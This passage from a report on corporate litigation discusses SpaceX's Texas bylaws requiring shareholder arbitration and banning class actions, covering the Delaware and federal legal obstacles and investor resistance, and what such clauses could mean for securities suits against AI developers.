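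Arbitration can also disadvantage the company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) was written by a lawyer who had long been sceptical of arbitration, because in its ordinary form it is informal, hard to predict and almost impossible to appeal. SpaceX tried to avoid these problems by making its arbitration resemble federal litigation in everything except the class action. But without class actions, a company can't use a class settlement to end nearly all the claims at once. Lawyers interviewed for Jarvis's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) expected a court challenge and thought SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

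#### The legal obstacles

SpaceX's ban on class actions has stronger legal support in arbitration than in court. The Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced such bans in arbitration agreements, but those decisions rest on the Federal Arbitration Act and do not clearly apply to the separate ban covering suits in the Texas court.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, presents a bigger obstacle. In 2025 the state amended its corporate law to require companies to let shareholders bring certain claims in at least one Delaware court. Doru Gavril and Mia Tsui, lawyers at Freshfields, argue that the new section still permits mandatory arbitration of federal securities claims, partly because it never mentions arbitration. EIN Presswire's *Rebuttal to “Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses”* replies that the amendment's official summary does mention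 it. According to that summary, a company may choose an arbitral forum only if shareholders can still sue in a Delaware court. The rebuttal is more convincing about what Delaware's legislators intended, but a court could still decide that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the state's law.

Shareholders can also resist mandatory arbitration clauses. Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, will generally oppose adding them to existing companies' rules, according to Goodwin's *Reactions to the SEC’s Change in Policy to Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025). At newly listed companies that already have them, it may recommend voting against the directors responsible for governance.

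Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors at New York University, nevertheless think arbitration is "poised to reshape corporate litigation", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026). They also expect it to change how states compete for companies. If the courts uphold SpaceX's bylaws, other companies will have a reason to incorporate in Texas, and Delaware will have to choose between losing some of them and relaxing its rule.

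For now, too few companies have these clauses to affect the number of AI suits. The clauses are most likely to spread among companies going public, which can adopt them before outside investors have a vote. An AI developer that listed in Texas with SpaceX's rules could stay out of the trackers' totals even if it misled its shareholders.
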